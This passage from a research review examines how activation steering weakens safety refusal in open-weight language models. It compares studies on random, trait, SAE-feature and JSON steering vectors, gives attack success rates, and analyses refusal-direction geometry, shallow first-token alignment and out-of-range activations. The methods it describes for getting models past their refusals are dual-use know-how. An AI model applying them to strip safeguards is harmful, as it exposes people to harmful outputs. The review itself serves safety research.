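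Korznikov and colleagues also tested larger models, but the rates they give for these come from a deliberate attack that combines selected random directions into one vector. This vector made Llama-3.1-70B answer 50.4% of harmful requests, about double the rate for ordinary random vectors, which must have reached about 25% at a strength chosen to maximize compliance. On Falcon3-7B, the rate was 63.4% for the attack and 5.7% for ordinary random vectors. They report that the attack performed worse on Qwen2.5-32B but give no figure in the text. Random steering can therefore make a 70B model answer harmful requests, but these results don't show that the 70B model is more sensitive than a smaller Llama, because the text gives no rate for one in the same test.

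The study of steering vectors derived from insecure code gives two conflicting rates for the largest of its three Qwen3.5 models. These rates imply opposite trends with model size, so the study doesn't establish whether larger models are more affected.

The audit by Li and colleagues covered three families and a few sizes, which is too few to settle how model size matters. Only Qwen2.5 was tested at more than one size, so the trend they report rests on four models. Families also differ a lot. With prefix injection, Qwen2.5-7B changed almost five times as much as Llama-2-7B, which is about the same size. Li and colleagues also report that overlap with the refusal direction has a steeper effect in larger models, but this finding depends on the same few models. A better test would steer several sizes from more than one family, at the same relative depth and the same strength relative to the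 activations.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table compares the main experiments in the five studies. "Own length" means that the strength multiplies the vector at its original length.

| Study | Models | Layer and reason | Strength | Steered tokens | Harmful requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Falcon-H1 (3B to 70B) | Middle by default; layer 19 for SAE features, to match the autoencoder | 0.25 to 2 × average activation length | Prompt and answer, except special tokens | JailbreakBench, plain | Qwen3-8B |
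| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 (3B to 32B) | 44% to 75% of depth, for steering effect | −1.5 to 1.5 × own length | Prompt only or all later tokens (descriptions differ) | JailbreakBench, plain and two templates | GPT-4o-mini |
| Li and Kasneci | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | 41% to 64% of depth, for steering effect | −1.5 to 1.5 × own length | All | JailbreakBench, plain and six attacks | StrongREJECT |
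| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 7B | Nine layers for compliance; one for JSON, for valid output | 1.3 for compliance; recomputed at each token for JSON | All | HarmBench, plain and automated attacks | HarmBench classifier |
| Goyal and Daumé | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B | One layer, to balance false refusals and safety | 0.5 to 4 × learned vector | One position | JailbreakBench, plain and 25 jailbreak prefixes | Llama Guard 2 |

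Comparing the strengths would require a common unit. A strength α on a vector v corresponds to

c = α‖v‖ / μ

in the units of Korznikov and colleagues, where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and μ is the average activation length at that layer. Both lengths vary between models and layers, and ‖v‖ also varies between traits. When Li and Kasneci trained their correction for steering vectors, they used strengths of ±0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B but only ±0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B, because the larger model's activations were larger at the chosen layer.

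Reported rates of harmful answers vary even for unsteered models. On plain JailbreakBench requests, Korznikov and colleagues found that unsteered Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 0% of the time, while Li and Kasneci found 2.4% and Goyal and Daumé found 12%. Differences between the judges used to score the answers probably explain much of this gap, though the studies may also have used different requests or generated the answers differently. The 12-point gap is larger than many of the effects of steering on plain requests.

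Because the judge and the requests can differ between studies, a rate of 4.6% in one and 20% in another doesn't show that the second model or vector is more dangerous. Comparisons within a study are more reliable.

### Which kinds of model researchers have tested

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can test it only on open-weight models or through a service that offers steering. The five studies mostly used dense transformers released between 2023 and 2025. Dense models apply all their weights to every token. Falcon-H1 instead combines attention with a state-space component, which carries information from earlier tokens in a different way.

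There is very little evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, or on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. GPT-OSS-20B is both, and Xiong and colleagues found that compliance steering made it easier to jailbreak. But one test with 50 requests can't show whether reasoning or the mixture-of-experts design affected the result.

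Reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs could both change the effect of steering. A vector applied to every token also alters a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which might weaken its refusal further or give it more chances to identify a request as harmful. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router uses the residual stream to select which MLPs process each token. Steering could therefore change which MLPs run as well as their inputs.

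None of the five studies tested an open-weight model released in 2026. Two of the persona and fine-tuning studies included Qwen3.5 models from that year, but neither tested random directions, SAE features or output formats on them, so the two studies don't show how sensitive these models are to the most ordinary kinds of steering.

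## Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the effect?

Overlap with the refusal direction explains some of the effect for contrastive vectors but very little for random directions and SAE features. Li and colleagues found that trait vectors pointing away from refusal made jailbreaks easier, while those pointing toward it made them harder. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlap from the vectors, roughly four fifths of the change in safety remained.

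### The projection argument

The hypothesis builds on the finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction, r, controls whether a model refuses. The projection of an activation h onto this direction, r̂·h, is a single number that measures how far h extends along it. Suppose that the model refuses whenever this number is above some threshold. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the projection becomes

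r̂·(h + αv) = r̂·h + α‖v‖ cos(v, r)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector v, and cos(v, r) is the cosine of the angle between v and the refusal direction r. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When α is positive, a negative cosine lowers the projection, and the model complies if the projection falls below the threshold.

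An example with invented numbers shows how little overlap this takes. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and a projection of 20 onto r, and the model refuses when the projection is above 10. A developer adds a vector with a length of 75 and a cosine of −0.15 with r. The projection changes by 75 × −0.15 = −11.25, to 8.75, so the model no longer refuses. A cosine of −0.15 means an angle of about 99 degrees, so a vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can still stop the model from refusing.

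A random direction would have far less effect. In a space with d dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine of 0.016 and a shift of about 1.2, up or down. A random vector would need a cosine below −0.133 to cross the threshold. That is more than eight times the typical size and would practically never happen.

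The result also depends on the margin. If the projection started at 11 instead of 20, a cosine of −0.013 or lower would be enough, and about one random vector in five would meet that threshold. Jailbreak prompts may work partly by reducing the margin, since Arditi and colleagues found that character strings like those GCG adds to a request suppress the refusal direction.

If overlap with the refusal direction explains why steering weakens refusal, a vector's cosine with r should predict its effect on safety, and removing the overlap should make the vector harmless. Every vector that weakens refusal should also make the model comply first with the requests it had refused by the smallest margins.

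### Predicting the effect of trait vectors

Li and colleagues tested the first prediction on the trait vectors from their audit. For each vector, they calculated how steeply the attack success rate (ASR) rose with steering strength:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts this slope from the vector's cosine with r. The table gives R², the share of the variation in slope between vectors that the line accounts for.

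| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With prefix injection, which Li and colleagues treat as the main test, R² was at least 0.85 in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, where steering hardly changed the ASR, so there was almost nothing to predict. The relationship did appear for this model in the other two settings. In 17 of the 18 regressions, vectors that pointed further away from refusal raised the ASR significantly more.

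The size of the effect varied widely. For Qwen2.5-14B with prefix injection at a strength of 1.5, the line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 with r raises the ASR by about 27 points more than a vector at right angles to r. For Llama-2-7B, the difference is only about 5 points.

Li and colleagues interpret the steeper lines of larger models as greater sensitivity to the overlap. But on plain requests, the lines for the four Qwen models are about equally steep regardless of size. The cosine also leaves out the length of the vector, which the projection argument includes. If a larger model's vectors are longer relative to its refusal margin, the same cosine will have a bigger effect.

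Each regression uses only nine vectors, one for each trait. Li and colleagues don't state this number, but it follows from their nine traits and single layer per model, and it fits the p-value they report for Qwen2.5-3B. With nine points, an R² of 0.87 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.97. The results for the six models also aren't independent, because the same nine sets of questions produced the vectors for all of them. Li and colleagues also observe that the cosines form two groups, one for vectors that point toward refusal and one for vectors that point away from it. A line through two groups can fit well even if the cosine predicts little within each group.

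### Removing the overlap

To test whether the overlap causes the change in safety, Li and colleagues removed it from each steering vector:

v⊥ = v − (r̂·v) r̂

This changes only the steering vector, so it is a much smaller intervention than removing r from the model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues did. The edited vector doesn't shift the projection at the steered layer, so it would no longer affect refusal if the projection argument were the whole explanation.

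Most of the effect remained. Averaged over the three types of prompt, the typical change in ASR shrank by 25% in Llama-2-7B, 15% in Gemma 7B, 11% in Qwen2.5-3B and 19% to 20% in the three larger Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-14B with prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

The part that Li and colleagues removed was probably small too. In the invented example, it would be 15% of the vector's length, and removing it would shorten the vector by only about 1%. That change in length would hardly reduce the effect by a fifth, so the direction of the removed part must matter. Removing an equally long part in another direction would have been a useful control.

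The averages may understate how much the overlap contributes. They include every change in ASR, up or down, and almost any disturbance will alter a few borderline answers, even with the overlap removed. These changes could matter on plain requests, where the average change was already small, but they can't account for the 17.4 points that remained in Qwen2.5-14B.

### How a strong correlation can go with a small contribution

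R² measures how well the cosine predicts differences in effect between vectors, not how much of each vector's effect the overlap causes. For example, three hypothetical vectors with cosines of −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15 might raise the ASR by 10, 20 and 30 points, which is a perfect correlation. If the overlap caused only a fifth of each rise, the vectors would still raise the ASR by 8, 16 and 24 points without it. The cosine would predict the whole effect because the unknown cause of the other four fifths grows in proportion to the overlap.

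The edited vectors suggest that something like this happened. On average they kept most of their effect, even though they all have a cosine of zero. The fitted line gives them all the same slope, which should be close to zero because vectors with negative cosines generally raised the ASR and those with positive cosines lowered it.

One possible reason is that r only roughly matches s, the direction that matters at the steered layer. Suppose that a trait vector overlaps with r only because it overlaps with s. Removing r from the vector then reduces its component along s by a fraction cos²(r, s). If the change in ASR is proportional to this component, a 20% reduction in that change implies a cosine between r and s of about 0.45. The cosine with r would still rank the vectors correctly, because each vector's overlap with r would be 0.45 times its overlap with s.

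This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues. If r matched s so poorly, the model should have kept refusing most of the time after r was removed from its activations, but removing r stopped most refusals.

The regression and the ablation also measure different things. The slope is the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting a vector, so any damage that occurs with both signs cancels out. If a vector raises the ASR by 20 points when added and by 10 when subtracted, the slope reflects only the 10-point difference, while the averages in the ablation test include both increases. Since Li and colleagues found that subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect, this difference in measurement probably explains only a small part of the gap.

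### Harmful features at right angles to refusal

Korznikov and colleagues tested the same hypothesis on SAE features and rejected it. They took the 30 features that broke the most requests on Llama-3.1-8B and calculated each one's cosine with the refusal direction. The paper lists seven of them:

| Requests broken, of 100 | Cosine with r |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.0052 |
| 29 | −0.0220 |
| 29 | −0.0146 |
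| 27 | 0.0008 |
| 26 | 0.0166 |
| 25 | 0.0237 |
| 25 | −0.0062 |

These values are about what random directions would give. Their root mean square is 0.015, compared with 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The signs show no pattern either, with four positive and three negative. In the invented example, the most harmful feature would shift the projection by 0.4, but reaching the threshold would take a shift of −10.

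Korznikov and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.027 with r across all 30 features, but don't say whether they ignored the signs when averaging. If they did, the mean is about twice what random directions would give, and if they didn't, the features point slightly toward r on average. Either way, the shift in the example would be only about 2.

The sign of that lean is uncertain, because Korznikov and colleagues describe the refusal direction as one that bypasses safety when added, whereas adding r makes a model refuse. A reversed sign wouldn't change the main result, since the cosines are tiny either way.

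Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with nonlinear parts of the model in some more complex way. Their test shows that the strongest features don't usually cause harm through a large overlap with the refusal direction. It doesn't rule out a weak correlation between overlap and harm across all features, because they didn't compare the harmful features with those that broke refusal on few or no requests.

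### Different kinds of vector

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of vector. Contrastive vectors come from average differences between sets of examples, and those differences can easily include how willing the model is to comply with a request. Zhong and Li built a vector for a compliant personality, and its cosine with r was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. These are about 12 and 17 times the typical magnitude for a random direction.

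The cosine alone doesn't rule out direct cancellation, though Zhong and Li describe their vector as approximately at right angles to refusal and argue that cancellation can't explain its effect. A cosine of −0.15 was enough in the invented example. Whether −0.18 is enough in a real model depends on how strong the steering is and how wide the refusal margin is.

Random directions and most SAE features have no such built-in overlap. Fewer than one random vector in 1,000 has a cosine below −0.05 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, yet more than a third of the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues tested overcame refusal on at least five requests. A small overlap could still be enough for requests that the model barely refuses. But if that were the explanation, any vector that worked on a difficult request should also have worked on all the easier ones, and Korznikov and colleagues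 found that success on one request was a poor predictor of success on another.

The choice of model may matter too. Li and colleagues didn't test Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for the SAE results. In Li and Kasneci's tests, both adding and subtracting trait vectors made that model less safe, and overlap with r can't explain harm in both directions.

Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, the cosine predicted the effect of trait vectors well (R² of 0.85 to 0.92), but random vectors still produced harmful answers 3.8% of the time. So, at least in this model, steering seems to weaken refusal both through overlap with r and in some other way. A direct test would be to repeat Li and colleagues' regression on the thousands of random vectors and SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues have already tried.

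### Several directions that control refusal

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect that remained after their ablation. The first is that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector that does not overlap with r may still push against one of the others.

The most detailed evidence comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of averaging activations, they trained a vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones, with little change to other answers. They then looked for whole sets of such vectors, of the form

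r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to each other, and the combinations form a cone with N dimensions. Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen models, more of the cone's directions worked poorly as its dimension grew, especially in the smaller models.

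Wollschläger and colleagues also found several directions that work independently, meaning that removing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear in the activations at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of them together weakened refusal more than removing the standard refusal direction. However, they trained every direction toward the same target answers, which they had produced with the standard direction, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

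This account can still be consistent with the finding that removing r alone stops most refusals. If a model needs several signals at once to refuse, losing any one of them could make it comply. A steering vector could then weaken refusal by opposing any of these signals.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety fine-tuning changed the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction for refusal and smaller directions, for features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, that strengthen or weaken the dominant one. A vector that made a request look more like fiction could therefore reduce refusal without pointing against r itself. This would fit Korznikov and colleagues' results with the "brand identity" feature, where some answers presented harmful content as part of a story, but nobody has shown that this feature overlaps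 with a direction for fiction.

The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Removing one of them from a steering vector would therefore reduce a push along another by only about 16% to 36%, the square of the cosine. Most of the reductions Li and colleagues measured fall in or near this range.

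But the kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared go well beyond safety, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. When the researchers removed the safety direction from the activations, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. The extra directions may therefore matter less for harmful requests than one would infer from the cosine similarities. Adding any of the 11 directions also had nearly the same effect, which was to increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

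The number of directions may depend on how developers train a model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) treats r as the average of many shifts, one for each harmful request, and measures how widely these shifts spread around the average. It reports that training on more varied refusal openings can increase the spread and make a model more resistant to the removal of r. If so, the share of a steering vector's effect that one direction explains should vary between models.

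Even with several refusal directions, direct overlap can't explain the effect of random vectors. The part of a random vector that lies within a k-dimensional space is typically √(k/4096) times as long as the whole vector. For k = 5, that is 3.5% of the length, or a push of 2.6 in the invented example. A typical push of 10 would require about 73 dimensions, far more than anyone has found, and even then many of the vectors would push toward refusal instead of away from it.

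### Later layers that restore the overlap

The second explanation is that later layers restore the effect the researchers removed when they edited the vector. The edited vector has no overlap with r at the steered layer, but it still changes the input to every later layer. Those layers may then add less of r to the residual stream than they otherwise would, which would lower the projection onto r a few layers after the steered one.

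Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of indirect influence. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one. Removing either direction from the activations weakened the other in later layers, so two directions at right angles can still affect each other. However, the trained direction controlled refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly an ordinary trait vector affects r.

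Zhong and Li's results also suggest that the effect of steering spreads as it passes through the layers. They added the compliant vector at layer 20 and then removed its direction from the activations at one chosen layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it at layer 20 raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 96.8%, but removal there mostly cancels the steering as soon as it is applied. Removing it at layer 22 raised the rate to 85.9%, and at layer 24 to only 49.8%. By layer 24, the vector had apparently caused other changes that removing its direction did not undo.

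In a related test, they added r while steering with the compliant vector. Llama refused only 2.6% of harmful requests when they added r at layer 14, before the steered layer. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%, and in Qwen2.5-7B it restored the normal rate of about 70%. The failure at layer 14 counts against the simplest projection argument, because the residual stream should have carried the extra r forward to offset the steering. The success at later layers is weaker evidence about the cause, because adding r makes models refuse even harmless requests and so could restore refusal no matter how steering had weakened it.

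Two experiments that Li and colleagues didn't run could help distinguish these explanations. The first would remove all the directions involved in refusal from the steering vector. If refusal depends on several directions, this should eliminate most of the effect, whereas removing r alone should not. If later layers restore the overlap, removing more directions should help little. The second experiment would hold the projection onto r at its normal value in every later layer. This should bring refusal back if those layers restore the overlap, but leave much of the damage in place if refusal depends on several independent directions.

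The later-layer explanation could also account for the effects of random vectors and SAE features, which the other explanation can't easily do. A vector with no overlap with r might disrupt the layers that detect harmful requests and keep them from producing a strong refusal signal. In that case, the projection of later-layer activations onto r should fall for requests the steered model answers and stay high for those it still refuses. Korznikov and colleagues compared r only with the features themselves, not with the steered model's activations.

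## What changes inside the model before it answers a harmful request?

Steering may weaken refusal in three main ways. It may change the first few words of the answer, make the model represent a harmful request as harmless, or push the activations outside the range in which safety training worked. The first explanation has the best support for vectors that change how an answer begins, and the third fits random vectors best, but none explains every result.

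Steering can change more than one thing inside the model at once. A vector that kept the model from recognizing a request as harmful would also make a refusing first word less likely. A change in the first word therefore doesn't show whether the vector affected the model's recognition of harm or only its choice of first word.

### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The rest of the answer seems to depend heavily on that opening. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the answers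 of safety-trained models with more and more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusal. The example answers in fine-tuning almost never begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, because people don't naturally write that way. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so once it always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

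The probability of an answer is the product of two parts:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest of the answer, given the opening)

A modest change in how a model opens its answers can affect safety much more than a modest change later on. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, those answers are always safe, and half of the other 2% are harmful. The harmful rate is then 1%. If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 90%, the harmful rate rises to 10% × 50% = 5%. If steering instead leaves the openings alone and makes 60% of the non-refusing answers harmful, the rate rises only to 2% × 60% = 1.2%.

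Korznikov and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so steering changes the first word only if a different word becomes the most probable. A refusing first word whose probability drops from 90% to 60% is still the most probable, so the model still refuses. If its probability drops from 55% to 40%, another word may overtake it. This could be why the same vector leaves most refusals unchanged and reverses a few completely.

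### Comparing the models token by token

Xiong and colleagues tested whether their compliance and JSON vectors mainly change the opening. They had another model, Mistral-7B, answer the HarmBench requests and kept the 125 answers that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful. They then ran the steered and unsteered versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma 7B on these same answers and compared their predictions at every token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be written as

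Dₜ = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum covers every possible token w at position t. The unsteered model gives w probability p(w), and the steered model gives it q(w). Dₜ is zero if the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

For both vectors and both models, the divergence was largest in the first few tokens, then quickly leveled off at low values. Given the same harmful beginning, then, the two versions continue in much the same way, as one would expect if steering mostly changes the opening. But many vectors might produce this pattern, because an answer can start in many ways and its later words depend strongly on the ones before them.

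The early peak also doesn't show that the model moved away from refusing. KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. If steering made a model begin with "Sorry" instead of "I cannot", the divergence at the first token would be large, but the model would still refuse. The JSON vector should cause an early peak on any request because it makes an opening brace more likely.

A better measure is the probability that the first word begins a refusal. When Sun and colleagues steered with their arousal vector, this probability closely tracked the refusal rate as it fell. This links the two, but researchers could learn more about the cause by controlling the opening. The opening would be responsible if a steered model gave harmful answers when it generated its own first words, but not when researchers started its answer with the unsteered model's refusal.

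In the "brand identity" test by Korznikov and colleagues, the model began with a refusal but still wrote a scam email. But all five answers they printed begin with "Note", which is not how Llama usually opens a refusal. Steering may have replaced the usual opening with one that makes the model much less likely to keep refusing.

The early peak isn't universal either. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered models over the course of an answer, using contrastive vectors at three times their natural length. The divergence roughly doubled during the answer on Qwen2.5-7B and grew 3.8 times over 100 tokens on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was about 19. With natural logarithms, a token one model would choose was typically more than 100 million times less probable under the other. Steering this strong changes far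 more than the opening. The researchers also averaged over five neighboring tokens, which would flatten a short peak at the start but not hide the later growth.

The point where an aligned model diverges most from an unaligned one seems to depend on training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, but trains a model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer. This model's divergence from an unaligned one is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Steering it would be a good test of whether a vector only changes the first words, because such a vector should weaken this model's safety behavior less than that of current models.

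### A harmful request that looks harmless

Xiong and colleagues also propose that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless ones. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, w·h, and compares it with a threshold. On the unsteered Llama-3-8B, the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy at every layer. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the sum by α(w·v), so, as with the refusal direction, a vector that points against w could make the probe classify a harmful prompt as harmless.

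To see whether this happens, they used t-SNE to plot activations from layer 30 of 32 in two dimensions and drew a line between the harmful and harmless prompts. Of the steered harmful prompts, 60.8% fell on the harmless side with compliance steering and 58.2% with JSON steering.

These percentages are weak evidence. t-SNE is designed to keep neighboring points from the original space close together in the picture, but it doesn't preserve larger distances or directions. The line therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed boundary in the model, and another run of t-SNE could put the same points on different sides. Xiong and colleagues call the picture qualitative and the line only illustrative.

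The comparison is also uneven, because the picture shows steered harmful prompts next to unsteered harmless ones. Adding a fixed vector moves both kinds of prompt equally, so the distance between them at the steered layer doesn't change. A steered harmful prompt could land near unsteered harmless prompts and still be easy to tell from steered harmless prompts, which are the relevant comparison in a deployed model.

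The percentages also do not match the model's behavior. They are almost equal for the two vectors, but compliance steering led Llama-3-8B to give harmful answers to about twice as many plain requests as JSON steering did.

A stronger test would use the linear probe in the full activation space. Researchers would train it on unsteered prompts, apply it to steered prompts of both kinds, and check whether the requests that cross the threshold are the ones the model answers. They could then push the activations back along w, without moving them along the refusal direction, to see if the model refuses again.

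Even then, the probe would have to detect harm rather than the model's decision to comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two appear at different tokens. They examined harmful requests that Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B had wrongly answered. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last token of the chat template, the activations resembled those for harmless requests that the models had accepted.

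A harmful request can therefore look harmless at the end of the prompt just because the model is about to answer it. This is a problem for Goyal and Daumé's explanation of why jailbreak prompts succeed on steered models, because they measured the overlap with harmless prompts at the last prompt token. Layer 30, shown in Xiong and colleagues' picture, is also so late that the model may already have settled on its answer.

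Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by adding a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so a word that usually signals compliance instead marked the request as harmful. On harmless requests, steering along a direction for harmfulness made Qwen2-7B start answering "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left its answer at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse and still identify a request as harmful.

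The same question would be a good test of an ordinary steering vector. The steered model should answer "No" more often if a compliance vector makes harmful requests look harmless, but keep answering "Certainly" if the vector only makes agreement more likely. A model steered toward JSON might wrap its reply in JSON, so researchers could compare the probabilities of the two words instead.

### Activations outside the usual range

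According to the out-of-range explanation, refusal fails because any large change to the model's activations gives later layers inputs unlike those they received during safety training. Shahani and Scheutz argue that refusal is more fragile than general abilities, which would explain why random vectors weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusal without lowering its exam scores.

This explanation can apply to random vectors because it doesn't depend on what the vector means. It is consistent with the equal average rates for random vectors and SAE features, the effect of changing noise, and the finding that success on one request is a poor predictor of success on another.

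The idea that steering weakens refusal by pushing activations outside their usual range doesn't explain why some vectors strengthen refusal. A vector and its opposite are equally long, so they should push activations about equally far from that range and do similar damage. That roughly fits Li and Kasneci's results for Llama-3.1-8B under AutoDAN, but not their results for the Qwen models, where reversing the vector usually reversed the effect. The idea also doesn't explain why activations outside the range should lead to a harmful answer rather than gibberish or a refusal.

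Azizi and colleagues provide evidence that size alone isn't what matters. They built contrastive vectors to strengthen refusal, but the vectors did the opposite. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62% to between 24% and 52% on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then calculated

H = ∇²L(v), with L(v) = −log P(first token of a refusal)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector v. The eigenvectors of H whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the directions in which a small change to v alters L most sharply. Azizi and colleagues removed the components of v along the top 15 of these directions. The refusal rate then rose to 88–98% on Qwen and 74–76% on Llama, in most cases higher than without steering.

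The edited vectors were typically at least 97% as long as the originals and pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.974. If refusal failed only because of how far steering moved the activations, the original and edited vectors should have reduced refusal by about the same amount. The exact rates are uncertain because each comes from 50 answers and the researchers counted refusals mainly by keywords. For the unsteered Mistral model, this method gave a refusal rate of 12%, while a language-model judge gave 52%.

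In another test, they steered along only the removed component, in the direction opposite to refusal. Llama refused all 100 requests. Qwen fully complied with 2% of 50 requests and gave partial, incoherent answers to 40%. So disturbing the model where it is most sensitive doesn't generally make it comply. Removing the same sensitive directions from random vectors would test whether those directions account for the harm there too.

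### Tracing a refusal vector through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested which parts of a model carry the effect of steering. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B with refusal vectors, both to cause refusals and to prevent them. They restored most of the connections between the model's components to their unsteered values and measured how much of the change in the predicted tokens remained.

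Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to preserve 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections carried almost none of it. On the two smaller models, vectors from three methods used largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities with each other were only 0.10 to 0.42. Two vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act on refusal in the same way, and comparing their cosine similarities would not show this.

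The researchers also looked at attention, which controls how much each token takes from earlier tokens and what information passes between them. When they fixed the amounts at their unsteered values, the performance of steering fell by only 8.83%. So these vectors work mainly by changing the information that attention passes on, rather than by making the model attend less to the dangerous words in a request.

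These results make general disruption an unlikely explanation for the effect of refusal vectors, but they may not apply to other steering vectors. Cheng and colleagues built their vectors to control refusal, so it isn't surprising that the effect follows specific paths. A random vector might spread its effect over many more connections. Researchers could test this with the same method. They could also use it to test the first-words explanation by reporting results for the first few tokens separately instead of averaging over the whole answer.

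### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | Random vectors | Trait vectors | Format vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First words | Only requests with a barely preferred refusing opening get a harmful answer | Harm depends on whether the vector makes refusing first words less likely | More harm if the format rules out a normal refusing opening |
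| Looks harmless | Almost no harm, because few random vectors point strongly against harmfulness | Harm if the vector points toward harmless requests, and less harm with the opposite sign | No harm unless the examples with and without the format also differ in how harmful they seem |
| Out of range | Harm grows with the vector's length until answers become incoherent | About the same harm as a random vector of equal length, with either sign | About the same harm as a random vector of equal length |

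The out-of-range explanation best fits the results for random vectors. The first-words explanation can explain some of the harm, but if random vectors only overturned the weakest refusals, success would depend less on which vector is paired with which request.

Trait vectors fit the other two explanations better, because reversing a vector's sign often reverses its effect. The arousal results favor the first-words explanation, since the researchers measured the refusing words directly. Nobody seems to have asked a model steered toward a trait whether a request is harmful, so the steering could still be changing how the model represents harm.

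The out-of-range explanation doesn't easily account for JSON steering, which moved activations only to a value along the vector that is typical of real JSON requests. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the steering was applied to every token, including many where that value would be unusual. The first-words explanation fits more easily, since a JSON answer leaves no room for the usual opening words.

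Li and Kasneci's vector for concise answers is harder to explain, because a refusal can also be short. The vector barely affected plain requests, as the first-words explanation would predict, but it made several jailbreaks much more successful. A useful control for both formats would be to ask the unsteered model for JSON or a short answer in the prompt and measure how often it still refuses. If refusal falls as much as it does with steering, the format itself is the likely cause; otherwise, the vector must be changing something else.

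## Can a steering vector be corrected so that refusal survives?

Developers can probably correct many steering vectors so that refusal survives, though each vector may need its own correction. In three models, Li and Kasneci brought attack success back to about its unsteered level or lower while keeping most of the steering effect. They conclude that the correction worked by removing a harmful part of the vector, but this explanation is less certain than the result. Researchers have tested alternative methods less thoroughly or only for other purposes.

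### Learning which direction to remove

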